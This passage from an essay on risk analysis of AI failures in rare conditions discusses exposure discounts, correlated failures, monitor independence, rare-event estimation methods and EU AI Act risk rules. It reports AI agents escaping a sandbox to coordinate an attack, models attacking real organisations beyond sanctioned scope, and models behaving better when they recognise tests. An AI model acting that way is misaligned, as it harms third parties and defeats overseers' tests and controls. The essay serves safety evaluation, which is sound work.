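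The objection also concerns the conditional failure rate more than the exposure. Safeguards may make a model less likely to attack a system it can reach, but they don't help the developer find out which systems the model can reach. A developer controls its own tests and can inspect them at any time. If it can still be wrong for months about which tests have internet access, its estimate of how many customers have connected a model to a hospital deserves even less confidence.

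A developer that averages only over its customers' deployments would also leave out these incidents, since none of them happened there. Anthropic avoids this in its risk report by assessing internal use separately and treating it as the more likely source of catastrophe.

### Choosing what to count

The developer also has to decide which operations belong in the calculation. Anthropic's figures show how much difference this makes:

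| What is counted | Share with a serious incident |
|---|---|
| All transcripts in the wider search | 7 in 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million |
| Test runs in the first search, in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet | 6 in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500 |
| Simulated repeats of the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 | About 4 in 5 |

The rate in the last row is about 55 million times the rate in the first. Anthropic built the simulation to recreate one of the incidents, so the high rate isn't surprising, and it is uncertain how well the result applies to real systems. In the same simulation, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time. All three rows can be correct, but a developer who reported only the first would badly mislead readers about what the model does when it reaches the internet during such a test.

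Even an accurate count goes out of date. Suppose the developer approves the hospital model when 1,000 sessions a day have access to a hospital network, and a year later 10,000 do. The same model now causes ten shutdowns a day instead of one. A good record can itself increase the number of these sessions, because customers are likely to give more access to a model that seems reliable.

Airlines, too, can change their exposure to fog by flying to different airports. But an airline generally needs approval before it modifies an autopilot, whereas a customer may be able to connect an AI model to a new tool in minutes, without telling the developer.

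Srivastava suggests attaching each piece of safety evidence to the exact configuration that produced it and giving it an expiry date. If a customer adds a tool, the evidence that depends on the old set of tools lapses, and the rest remains valid. Srivastava says nobody has yet tested whether this improves decisions. Someone would at least have to respond when exposure changes, provided that the developer or the customer records the change.

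### Copies share the same fault

When a pump in one refinery breaks, pumps in other refineries normally keep working. But every deployment of an AI model uses a copy of the same trained network, so an input that causes a failure in one hospital may cause the same failure in every hospital that uses the model. Extra copies don't provide a backup, just as extra flight computers don't if they all run the same faulty program.

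This means the average may not describe a typical day. Suppose that on one day in 1,000, an update to a widely used hospital program makes every session with network access end in a shutdown, and that no shutdowns happen on other days. The average is still one shutdown a day, or one in a billion sessions. But the developer would typically see a long run of days without any, then 1,000 in a single day. It would have a 91% chance of seeing none in its first 90 days.

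*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examines the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Of 533 agents in contact with the group as the attack accelerated, more than 90% quickly took part.

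The agents were influencing one another, so this doesn't show how many would have done the same alone. According to OpenAI, some refused to take part, which shows that copies don't always behave identically. But a risk analyst would have been badly wrong to count the 533 agents as 533 independent chances for one to hold back. More than one OpenAI model was involved, so using different models from the same company wouldn't have guaranteed independence either.

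One of the Anthropic incidents is simpler because the agents had no contact with each other. In four separate runs of the same exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company. In all four, it eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the company was real, but that never made it stop. These four attacks can't show how often the exercise led to one, but they suggest that a second copy of the model would have been a poor check on the first.

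### Misusers seek out the condition

A criminal who wants to shut down a hospital will look for a model that has access to one, or for a way of asking that gets past the model's safeguards, whereas fog is no more likely to form around aircraft with faulty altimeters. Tangermann's *Hackers Told Claude They Were Just Conducting a Test* describes how Chinese hackers used Claude to automate attacks on banks and governments while pretending to work for legitimate security-testing organisations. Genuine requests from security testers may be a small share of all use, but that share is a poor guide to how often attackers will pose as testers.

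In the hospital example, suppose attackers with stolen passwords run ten of the 1,000 daily sessions that have network access, and the model carries out their instructions half the time. They cause five shutdowns a day, and ordinary use causes about one more. A developer who measured the conditional rate by watching hospital staff would have found 1 in 1,000 and predicted one shutdown a day.

The exposure figure fails in a similar way. Even if only one deployment in a million has a weakness attackers can use, they need to find only one such deployment, and can then run as many sessions there as the customer's account allows. The FAA leaves sabotage out of the analysis, but an AI developer can't do so if misuse is one of the main dangers it is trying to limit.

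### An agent can create the condition

An AI agent may itself obtain the access that makes its behaviour dangerous. This would link the agent to its operating condition even more directly than the faulty airspeed display that also silences the stall warning.

To include this in the calculation, write e for the share of sessions that start with access and r for the failure rate in those sessions. Write g for the chance that an agent without access obtains it, and s for the failure rate once it has. Then

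overall rate = e × r + (1 − e) × g × s

The usual discount uses only the first term. In the example, e is 1 in a million and r is 1 in 1,000, which gives one shutdown a day. Suppose agents also obtain access on their own in 1 session in 10 million, and a fraction s = 1 in 10 of those sessions end in a shutdown. Setting s higher than r is reasonable because an agent that has already bypassed one limit may be more likely to do further damage. The second term then adds ten shutdowns a day from deployments the developer counted as harmless.

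To keep the second term to a tenth of the first, g would have to be no more than 1 in a billion. Showing this would take 3 billion sessions without a break-out, by the rule of three. Ordinary traffic would supply that many in three days, but the developer would have to be sure of noticing every break-out, and OpenAI took weeks to recognise the significance of the early ones.

The behaviour of OpenAI's agents also depended on the task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had been given an impossible task by mistake.

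Ordinary work also includes impossible tasks. A hospital employee might ask an agent to update a file that no longer exists or that the agent has no permission to open. If agents are more likely to look for extra access when they are stuck, the developer can't estimate g from a test in which every task has a solution.

### How much harm can one failure do?

An airliner crash can kill the people on board and some on the ground, so the number of deaths has a rough upper limit. Srivastava separates the size of the harm from the chance of failure:

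expected harm = P(failure) × P(harm, given the failure) × average severity of the harm

Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its average severity, and a discount for exposure lowers only the probability. If the average severity has no clear limit, a small probability may not be enough to make the expected harm acceptable.

Suppose a hospital shutdown that doesn't spread kills 0.1 patients on average, but 1 shutdown in 1,000 spreads to other hospitals and kills 1,000 people. The shutdowns that spread add one death per shutdown to the overall average, ten times as much as all the others. With one shutdown a day, the developer would expect to wait almost three years for the first that spreads. Until then, the average harm calculated from its records would be about one eleventh of the true average.

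Computer networks make this kind of spread plausible. In one of the incidents at Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that had no part in the exercise, and the model then accessed more of that company's infrastructure. Nobody died, and Anthropic's models kept to their assigned tasks. But Anthropic couldn't have worked out who was at risk by listing the systems in its test.

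A limit on severity is more believable when something physical or contractual enforces it. A model that can refund at most £50 each to 100 customers a day can cost the company up to £5,000 a day in refunds. That maximum holds only if the payment system itself enforces both limits.

### A narrow use with limits outside the model

The case for discounting is strongest when the customer has removed the danger by design, so the developer doesn't have to estimate how many deployments are dangerous. Suppose a hospital uses a model only to draft discharge letters. A separate program gives the model one patient's notes, receives plain text back and shows it to a nurse. The model can't run programs and has no password for any other system, and the separate program can't send commands to the network.

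Engineers can check each part of the argument for this deployment. They can inspect the connections to see what the model can reach, and the hospital can require a fresh review before anyone adds a new one. A malicious user can make the model write a bad letter but can't make the surrounding program send a command. A wrong instruction in a letter could still harm a patient. The design gives no reason to discount that failure, so the hospital needs a separate limit for it.

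In this example, the limits don't depend on the model's cooperation. Srivastava requires this of every limit on what a system may do, and would credit a safeguard only after someone has shown that it works under realistic failures. By this standard, the instruction telling Claude it had no internet access was not a limit, because it had no effect on the network. Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted targets would probably have kept Claude off the internet. That would have lowered the conditional failure rate but left the connection open.

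A monitor can also be less independent of the model than it seems. Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on transcripts of its first three incidents. Its newest live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. Another kind, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as a simulation. The model's fault and the monitor's failure had the same cause, so multiplying their probabilities would have greatly underestimated the chance of both occurring together.

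In the hospital example, suppose a gate between the model and the network lets through 1 dangerous command in 10,000. If the gate's failures are unrelated to the model's, shutdowns fall from one a day to one in about 27 years. If 1 dangerous command in 100 comes with an explanation that misleads the gate as well as the model, there is a shutdown about every 99 days. A simple gate that rejects every command of a certain type, whatever the explanation, doesn't have this weakness.

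OpenAI's sandbox was also a limit outside the model, and it failed. The agents in it could write and run their own code, had a lot of time, and could reach a service that was connected to the internet. A model that only returns text to one program has far fewer ways out. So the argument for discounting works for the letter-writing model, but it is much weaker for an agent that can use a whole computer. Unfortunately, developers have the most to gain from a discount for agents like these, because such agents can do more useful work and more harm.

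Since the incident, OpenAI has been building controls so that breaking into one test or one supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet. This resembles the FAA's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. Both depend on the remaining barriers being independent, and an agent that can find one unknown weakness may be able to find another.

A developer can protect against a mistake about the barriers by also limiting how often the model fails when it has access. The FAA does the same for the second failure in an aircraft with a hidden fault. If the hospital model had to stay below 1 dangerous command in 100,000 sessions with network access, and someone left the gate open for a whole year, the ten hospitals would have three or four shutdowns between them, compared with 365 at the original rate of 1 in 1,000.

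## Can an AI model's failure rate in rare conditions be measured?

A limit of 1 dangerous command in 100,000 sessions with hospital network access is useful only if the developer can show that the model meets it. Showing this takes about 300,000 sessions without a failure, by the rule of three. If real hospitals supply 1,000 such sessions a day, the developer would have to test the model on patients for about ten months.

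The developer can instead build a copy of a hospital network and count failures there. It can also measure how close the model comes to failing on a small set of test queries and extrapolate to a much larger number of queries. Or it can try to calculate the probability of a failure that is too rare to observe. Counting works well for failure rates of a few per cent. The other methods can estimate much lower rates, but they depend on assumptions that researchers have so far checked only on small models or over short extrapolations.

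### Building the condition and counting failures

Software conditions are easier to produce than a physical condition like fog. A developer can run a thousand copies of a simulated hospital at once, give the model access to each, and record how often it does something dangerous. The result is the model's conditional failure rate in the simulated hospital, with the safeguards and instructions the developer used.

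The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models in late July 2026. It gave the models live internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that 10 of the runs contained unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

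Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, and the exact 95% interval runs from 4.0% to 14.6%. AISI would have seen ten or more such runs only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 4.0%, and ten or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 14.6%.

The interval is probably too narrow because it assumes the runs were independent. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes a run in which an agent left information for agents in other runs so they could work together. AISI also stopped the exercises in progress when it discovered the problem, so some runs may have ended before anything could go wrong.

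The figure also pools seven very different models. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none from the other five. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore accounts for one or two of the ten failed runs, and Mythos 5 for the other eight or nine. If AISI had divided the runs equally, giving each model 17 or 18, Mythos 5 would have failed in about half of its runs, and the 8.2% average wouldn't describe any of the seven models.

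AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a simulation with no connection to real systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated the reply as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to list exactly what was in scope, the model still occasionally attacked targets that were not on the list.

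The uncertainty in these percentages depends on the number of runs. For example, 14 and 3 failures in 48 runs each would give 29.2% and 6.3%, and the interval around GPT-6 Astra's 29.2% would be about 17% to 44%. With ten times as many runs and the same percentage, it would be about 25% to 33%.

Neither exercise measured a failure rate in deployment. The July figure describes seven models in an unknown mixture, each with an attack to carry out, an internet connection and no filters. The later figures describe individual models in a simulated setting, where AISI had also switched off GPT-6 Astra's filters. An overall rate would require multiplying the test rate by the share of real sessions that resemble the test, and allowing for the filters. If 1 session in a million resembled the simulation in every respect, GPT-6 Astra's overall rate would be about 3 in 10 million. But nobody has established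 that share, and the test rate may not carry over to real systems.

The results are still useful for comparing models. In the same simulation, GPT-6 Astra's rate was more than four times GPT-5.6 Sol's, so a developer couldn't assume that the older model's safety record applies to the newer one. Astra's rate of 29.2% is also far too high for a developer to claim that the model needs no protection in this condition.

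### When the model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test. Write a for the share of test runs in which it does, r₁ for its failure rate in those runs, and r₀ for its failure rate in the rest. Then

measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

If the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, r₁ is zero and the measured rate is (1 − a) × r₀. If r₀ is also the failure rate in real use, the measured rate is then half the real rate for a model that recognises half of its tests, and one hundredth of the real rate for a model that recognises 99% of them.

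Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a study with OpenAI in September 2025. In an experimental training run, how often the model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. If the model never failed when it recognised a test, this increase alone would cut its measured failure rate by about a fifth, even if its behaviour in real use stayed the same. This error is small compared with the others in this section, but it would grow quickly as recognition approached 100%.

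More testing doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the hospital model fails in 1 in 1,000 real sessions but recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in them. Its failure rate in tests is 1 in 100,000, so it has a 74% chance of getting through 30,000 test sessions without a failure. By the rule of three, the developer would then conclude that the real rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, when it is ten times that limit.

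Rare conditions may be especially vulnerable to this, because testers usually have to simulate them. Developers can collect plenty of ordinary sessions from real use, but they have few real examples of dangerous ones to copy. A simulated hospital might have 20 patients, no telephone calls and no other users on its network.

Recognizing a test can also make the measured failure rate too high, since a model may take more risks if it believes nothing real is at stake. In one run in July, Mythos 5 reasoned that the website it was using was probably real but apparently still concluded that the people it targeted were part of the exercise. A model can therefore cause harm outside a test if it mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

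In 2026, AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its results for GPT-6 Astra. It has disagreed with Anthropic about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated. Failure counts alone can't show which explanation is right, because the measured rate falls if r₀ falls and also if a rises. AISI could learn more by gradually making the simulation more realistic. If awareness explains the improvement, failures should become more common as the clues that it is a simulation disappear.

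Researchers can count only the runs in which a model mentions being tested, so the true share of runs in which it recognizes a test may be higher. They could leave out the runs that mention a test and calculate the failure rate from the rest. This helps if the remaining runs are otherwise typical, but the most dangerous scenarios may also look the most artificial, so this method could leave out too many of them.

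Another approach is to test on prompts that resemble real use. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI does this to estimate how common various behaviours will be after release, but the method becomes imprecise when a behaviour is rare enough. A million realistic prompts may produce no failures, and the developer still has to estimate how many to expect in the next billion.

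### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone queries

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one on the thousandth attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

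A query's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces the dangerous behaviour. This distinguishes a query that produces the behaviour once in 1,000 attempts from one that does so once in a billion, even if both look safe when tried once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a large deployment.

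They first convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

This stretches the range from 0 to 1 into a scale with no upper or lower limit, so an extrapolated score always converts back into a valid probability. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and other extremes, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

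ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues find a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds has S = 1/n, so

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The last step in the original paper has a minus sign before b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct version.

In terms of probabilities, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same fraction. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and the top one has 1 in 63,000. The logarithms (base 10) are −6 and −4.8, so the fraction is 0.8. The forecast continues like this:

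| Number of queries | Expected highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 63,000 (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 6,900 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1 million | 1 in 290 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 18 |

If the developer tried each of the 1,000 queries once, they would probably see no failures. Yet the forecast is that a billion queries would include one that produces the dangerous behaviour in about 1 in 18 attempts. If the fraction were 0.85 instead of 0.8, that rate would be 1 in 65.

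The highest elicitation probability matters most when someone can find the worst query and repeat it. A certifier who limits the conditional failure rate needs the average over all queries in the condition. Jones and colleagues also forecast two quantities that are closer to this. One is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. The other is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

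1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if each query is unlikely to cause one. With a million queries, each with a 1 in a million chance of causing a failure, it is about 63%.

### How accurate are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers made forecasts from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against much larger sets of queries. They compared the method with one that assumes all the scores follow a bell curve, instead of fitting only the highest scores.

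| Quantity forecast | Typical error when fitting the highest scores | Typical error with a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

Fitting the highest scores is clearly better, but a 50-fold error is still large. If a forecast is 1 in 100,000, the true figure could easily be 1 in 2,000.

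Some forecasts were also off by far more than the average. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it errs on the cautious side more often.

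Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, because the researchers could calculate that without generating thousands of answers. In a smaller test, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that indicated useful information. The forecasts in that test were typically within a factor of 1.5. This is encouraging, but some of the probabilities were large, which limits a forecast's possible relative error.

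In one experiment that resembles the problem of rare deployments, they generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions with which a customer adapts a model to a task such as sales or medical advice. They used small samples to forecast how many of these prompts would lead the model to choose a misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, in a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell curve. A developer could use the same method to forecast how many customers' deployments are dangerous, but a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor predictor of what it does with real tools.

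The largest deployments in these tests were only 1,000 times the size of the test sets. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is an extrapolation by a factor of a million, and checking it would require running close to a billion queries. Jones and colleagues also drew test and deployment queries from the same source and did not study attackers who change their queries in response to the model's answers.

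### A rare kind of query that the test leaves out

Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the forecast depends on two assumptions, that the straight line continues far beyond the test scores and that the test includes the kinds of query that cause the highest scores in deployment.

The second assumption is more worrying for rare conditions. Suppose 1 hospital query in 100,000 contains an unusual error message that often leads the model to shut down the network. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including one of these queries, while a deployment of a million queries would include about ten. The line fitted to the other queries doesn't account for failures caused by the error message, however well it fits those queries. Drawing the test queries at random from real use doesn't solve this, because a small random sample usually misses rare kinds of query.

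Schwarzer and Niekum found such underestimates with real prompts, which users had sent to chatbots and others had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for a set of 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

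Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis reconciles this with Jones and colleagues' finding that the method overestimates more often than it underestimates. Random variation in the test scores tends to push the forecast up, while a missing kind of query pushes it down. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, one model wrote all the queries for a substance from the same instructions, so the queries were probably more alike than those of real users.

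Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, measure the forecast error, and adjust the model to reduce that error. They allow each adjustment only if it makes the model safer on the input concerned. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. On the toxic prompts, the median improvement was a factor of 3.3. The method can't help with a rare condition that nobody has thought to include in the training set.

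### Estimating a probability too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, started a line of research on what they call low probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has a given property when that is too rare to see by sampling. The model and the exact probability of each input are known. If 65,000 random inputs produce no failures, ordinary sampling can't distinguish a probability of 1 in 10 million from 1 in a billion.

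The researchers used a very simple definition of failure: the model's next token, a word or piece of a word, is a particular one they have chosen. Their models had one, two or four layers, far fewer than a commercial language model. For each of eight types of random text, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs to measure how often each token appeared, and chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method then estimated those probabilities using about 65,000 runs. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the measured values for the rarest tokens are rough.

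Two of their methods use importance sampling, concentrating on inputs that make the model more likely to produce the chosen token. If the search for such inputs finds none that produce the token, the estimate is zero.

Another method doesn't require finding an input that causes the failure. It works as follows:

1. Run n random inputs and record the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates a score for each possible token.
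2. Split each record into two parts, one that pushes towards the chosen token and a remainder, so that the two parts are uncorrelated across the sample.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial records.
4. Count the share of these records that would make the model produce the token.

65,000 inputs give about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect a probability of one in a billion. But the method treats the two parts as independent, and two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, for instance if both take extreme values on the same unusual inputs. The same problem arose with the altimeter fault and damp air.

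In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling did best, followed by the recombination method, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that don't need an example of failure, because sometimes nobody can find one. For instance, a model might scramble its input with a cryptographic function. Finding an input that produces a given scrambled output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

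Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the recombination method tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities. Their method instead keeps the activations that come closest to producing the chosen token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. If 1 in 10 passes at each of nine thresholds, the estimated probability is one in a billion, although no step requires measuring anything rarer than 1 in 10. Making the copies requires a mathematical description of what activations normally look like, and any error in this description carries over into the estimate.

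Which method is better depends on how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. Wu and Hilton score an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, where lower is better. The recombination method can beat Parulekar and Liu's under this scoring because it tends to overestimate. When overestimates and underestimates count about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method does better on two of the three models and about the same on the third. A safety certifier would usually prefer an overestimate, but a method that tends to overestimate on small models may not do so on others.

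Both papers study situations very different from the hospital example, in which a model shuts down a network through a long series of actions that each depend on what happened before. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single-token outputs are unrealistic, and that the failures people worry about probably involve long answers or interaction with the outside world. They also used only random text in which each token is chosen independently, because one of their methods requires it.

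### Rare answers from larger models

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to full answers from larger models. For a given query, they alter the model's activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

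Suppose the original model answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in ten. In 500 answers each, the original would probably give no harmful answers and the unsafe version about 50. If each of those 50 has a weight of 1 in 1,000, the estimated rate for the original is 50 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues got estimates of this size from 500 answers, and in their tests the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. They checked some of the estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per query, which is too few to confirm probabilities much below 1 in 10,000.

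The unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the original model can fail in two ways and the unsafe version hardly ever produces one of them, the sample will usually miss that one and the estimate will be too low. If an example does turn up, its weight is so large that it can dominate the estimate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the unsafe version by sampling only from the original model. They concentrate on partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure, so their method depends on how well the model's internal signals identify those answers.

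These estimates apply to one query at a time. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be far off for the wordings users choose. To get a conditional failure rate, a developer has to average over all the queries in the condition, which brings back the problem of rare kinds of query. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that failures concentrate in certain parts of the input range, and samples those parts more heavily to measure very low error rates. This saves many runs if the search finds all the dangerous parts.

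A developer who has measured how often a model fails in a rare condition may still have to guess how often that condition occurs. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates how often attackers succeed across a fleet of deployments, and treats the share of malicious use as a number the analyst can adjust. The public collections of attacks were too small to model real behaviour. One has about 200 distinct types, and adding variants brought the total to only about 2,000. The method can show how the overall rate changes if 1 in 100 or 1 in a million users is an attacker, but it can't show which of these is true.

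### What a statistical certificate guarantees

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certifying AI systems against limits like those used in aviation. A public authority would first set the acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it covers. Testers would then calculate a statistical upper limit on the system's actual failure rate, without seeing inside the system. Levy and Perl call this upper limit "definitive", but it depends on several assumptions.

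The method starts with one input, such as a photograph of a road. Testers make many copies of it, each with a small random change no larger than a set size. For each copy, they record the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer. They fit a bell curve to these scores, transforming the data first if necessary, and use the curve to calculate how often a random change would push a wrong answer's score over a threshold. To cover a whole category, such as all photographs of pedestrians, they repeat this for a random selection of inputs and average the results.

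When failure rates are low, the estimate depends mostly on the assumed bell curve. Suppose the threshold is six standard deviations above the average score. Under a bell curve, the chance of exceeding it is about one in a billion. But the highest of 1,000 scores would typically be only a little more than three standard deviations above the average, so there is little data to check the part of the curve used for the estimate. Wu and Hilton tried a simple method that also fitted a bell curve to a model's scores, and it did hardly better than guessing the same number for every token. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell-curve assumption doesn't always hold, and give language models with random spelling changes as an example.

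For a category, the certificate also includes a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. For 95% confidence and a margin of t, it requires

n = ln 40 / (2t²)

inputs. A margin of one percentage point takes about 18,000 inputs, which is practical. A margin of 1 in 100,000 takes about 18 billion, whereas the rule of three needs only 300,000 trials without a failure to support a limit of the same size. The formula also covers only the chance involved in selecting the inputs. If the bell curve is wrong for each input, the margin doesn't account for it.

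There is some evidence that the method is accurate on small networks. In a comparison with exact calculations on networks of only 300 neurons, its estimates were within 1% of the true probabilities and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours. If the 1% is a difference in percentage points, the comparison provides little evidence that the method is accurate for failure rates as low as 1 in 10,000.

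The certificate doesn't cover much of what makes rare conditions dangerous. Small random changes to a clear photograph may never produce anything like thick fog. The method tests only inputs that the network classifies correctly before the changes, so a pedestrian that it already misses doesn't count as a failure. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks, comparing this to the way aviation treats failures as random events. But aviation regulators don't rely on a failure rate for software.

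It is still a good idea to choose the limit separately from measuring the failure rate, because someone then has to state publicly which inputs the rate covers. If an authority applied the limit to all of a model's sessions, the model could pass while failing often in hospitals. If it applied the same limit only to sessions with hospital network access, the limit would cover the conditional failure rate, which the developer couldn't lower by selling more chatbots to online shops.

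## What do AI rules and safety frameworks require?

None of the main AI rules sets a maximum probability for a catastrophic failure. Levy and Perl compared the approaches of the European Union, China and the United States, and found that none defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or provides a way to check whether a system's risk is acceptable. Chinese regulators classify AI services mainly by their capacity to shape political discourse. The best-known American framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary, and Congress had passed no binding AI law as of early 2026.

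AI developers have no equivalent of the FAA's appendix, where aircraft makers can look up how much credit to take for a condition's rarity. The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing this, because its definition of risk includes the probability of harm.

### Probability and severity in the AI Act

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and the level of risk determines what a company has to do. The Act prohibits some uses of AI, such as inferring employees' emotions at work for most purposes. It imposes requirements on high-risk systems and leaves most others alone. A tool that helps judges interpret the law is high-risk by default because it is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, but its provider can remove it from that category by concluding that it poses no significant risk.

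Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) note in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the European Commission hasn't presented a method for reaching that conclusion, although companies will have to make these assessments once the Act applies in full. They also show that the result can change depending on how a provider interprets probability, severity and their combination.

A provider could give the small probability that one interaction causes harm, or the much larger probability that at least one interaction does so during a year. The definition doesn't specify which to use.

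It also doesn't settle what to do when a provider has seen no harm. After 1,000 harmless sessions, one provider could estimate the probability of harm as zero, while another could use the rule of three and report an upper bound of 3 in 1,000. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the first approach gives companies a reason to collect little data. If the condition is rare, a company could lack data on it without trying to, because a thousand ordinary sessions would probably include none with access to a hospital network.

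The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them, which gives the average harm per year. Suppose system A has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a harm that a regulator scores at 1,000, and system B has a 1 in 2 chance per year of causing a harm scored at 4. The product is 0.1 for A and 2 for B. A regulator with a threshold of 1 would regulate B and ignore A, even though A could do far more damage.

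Gasiola and colleagues call the alternative "severity-first". The regulator sets a severity threshold and considers probability only for systems above it. With a threshold of 100, the regulator would examine A and drop B. They argue that the AI Act works roughly this way. For example, the EU restricts live biometric identification by police in public places without first assessing how probable the harm is.

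A severity-first rule can still let rarity lower a system's risk classification. As Gasiola and colleagues interpret it, a system on the list of sensitive uses may stop counting as high-risk if harm turns out to be improbable. The regulator ignores rarity when drawing up the list, but the provider can consider it when classifying its own product. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever interpretation leads to the fewest obligations, and suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations. The maker of the hospital model would then have to publish the model's failure rate in sessions with network access as well as the much lower rate across all sessions.

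### Deciding what risk is acceptable

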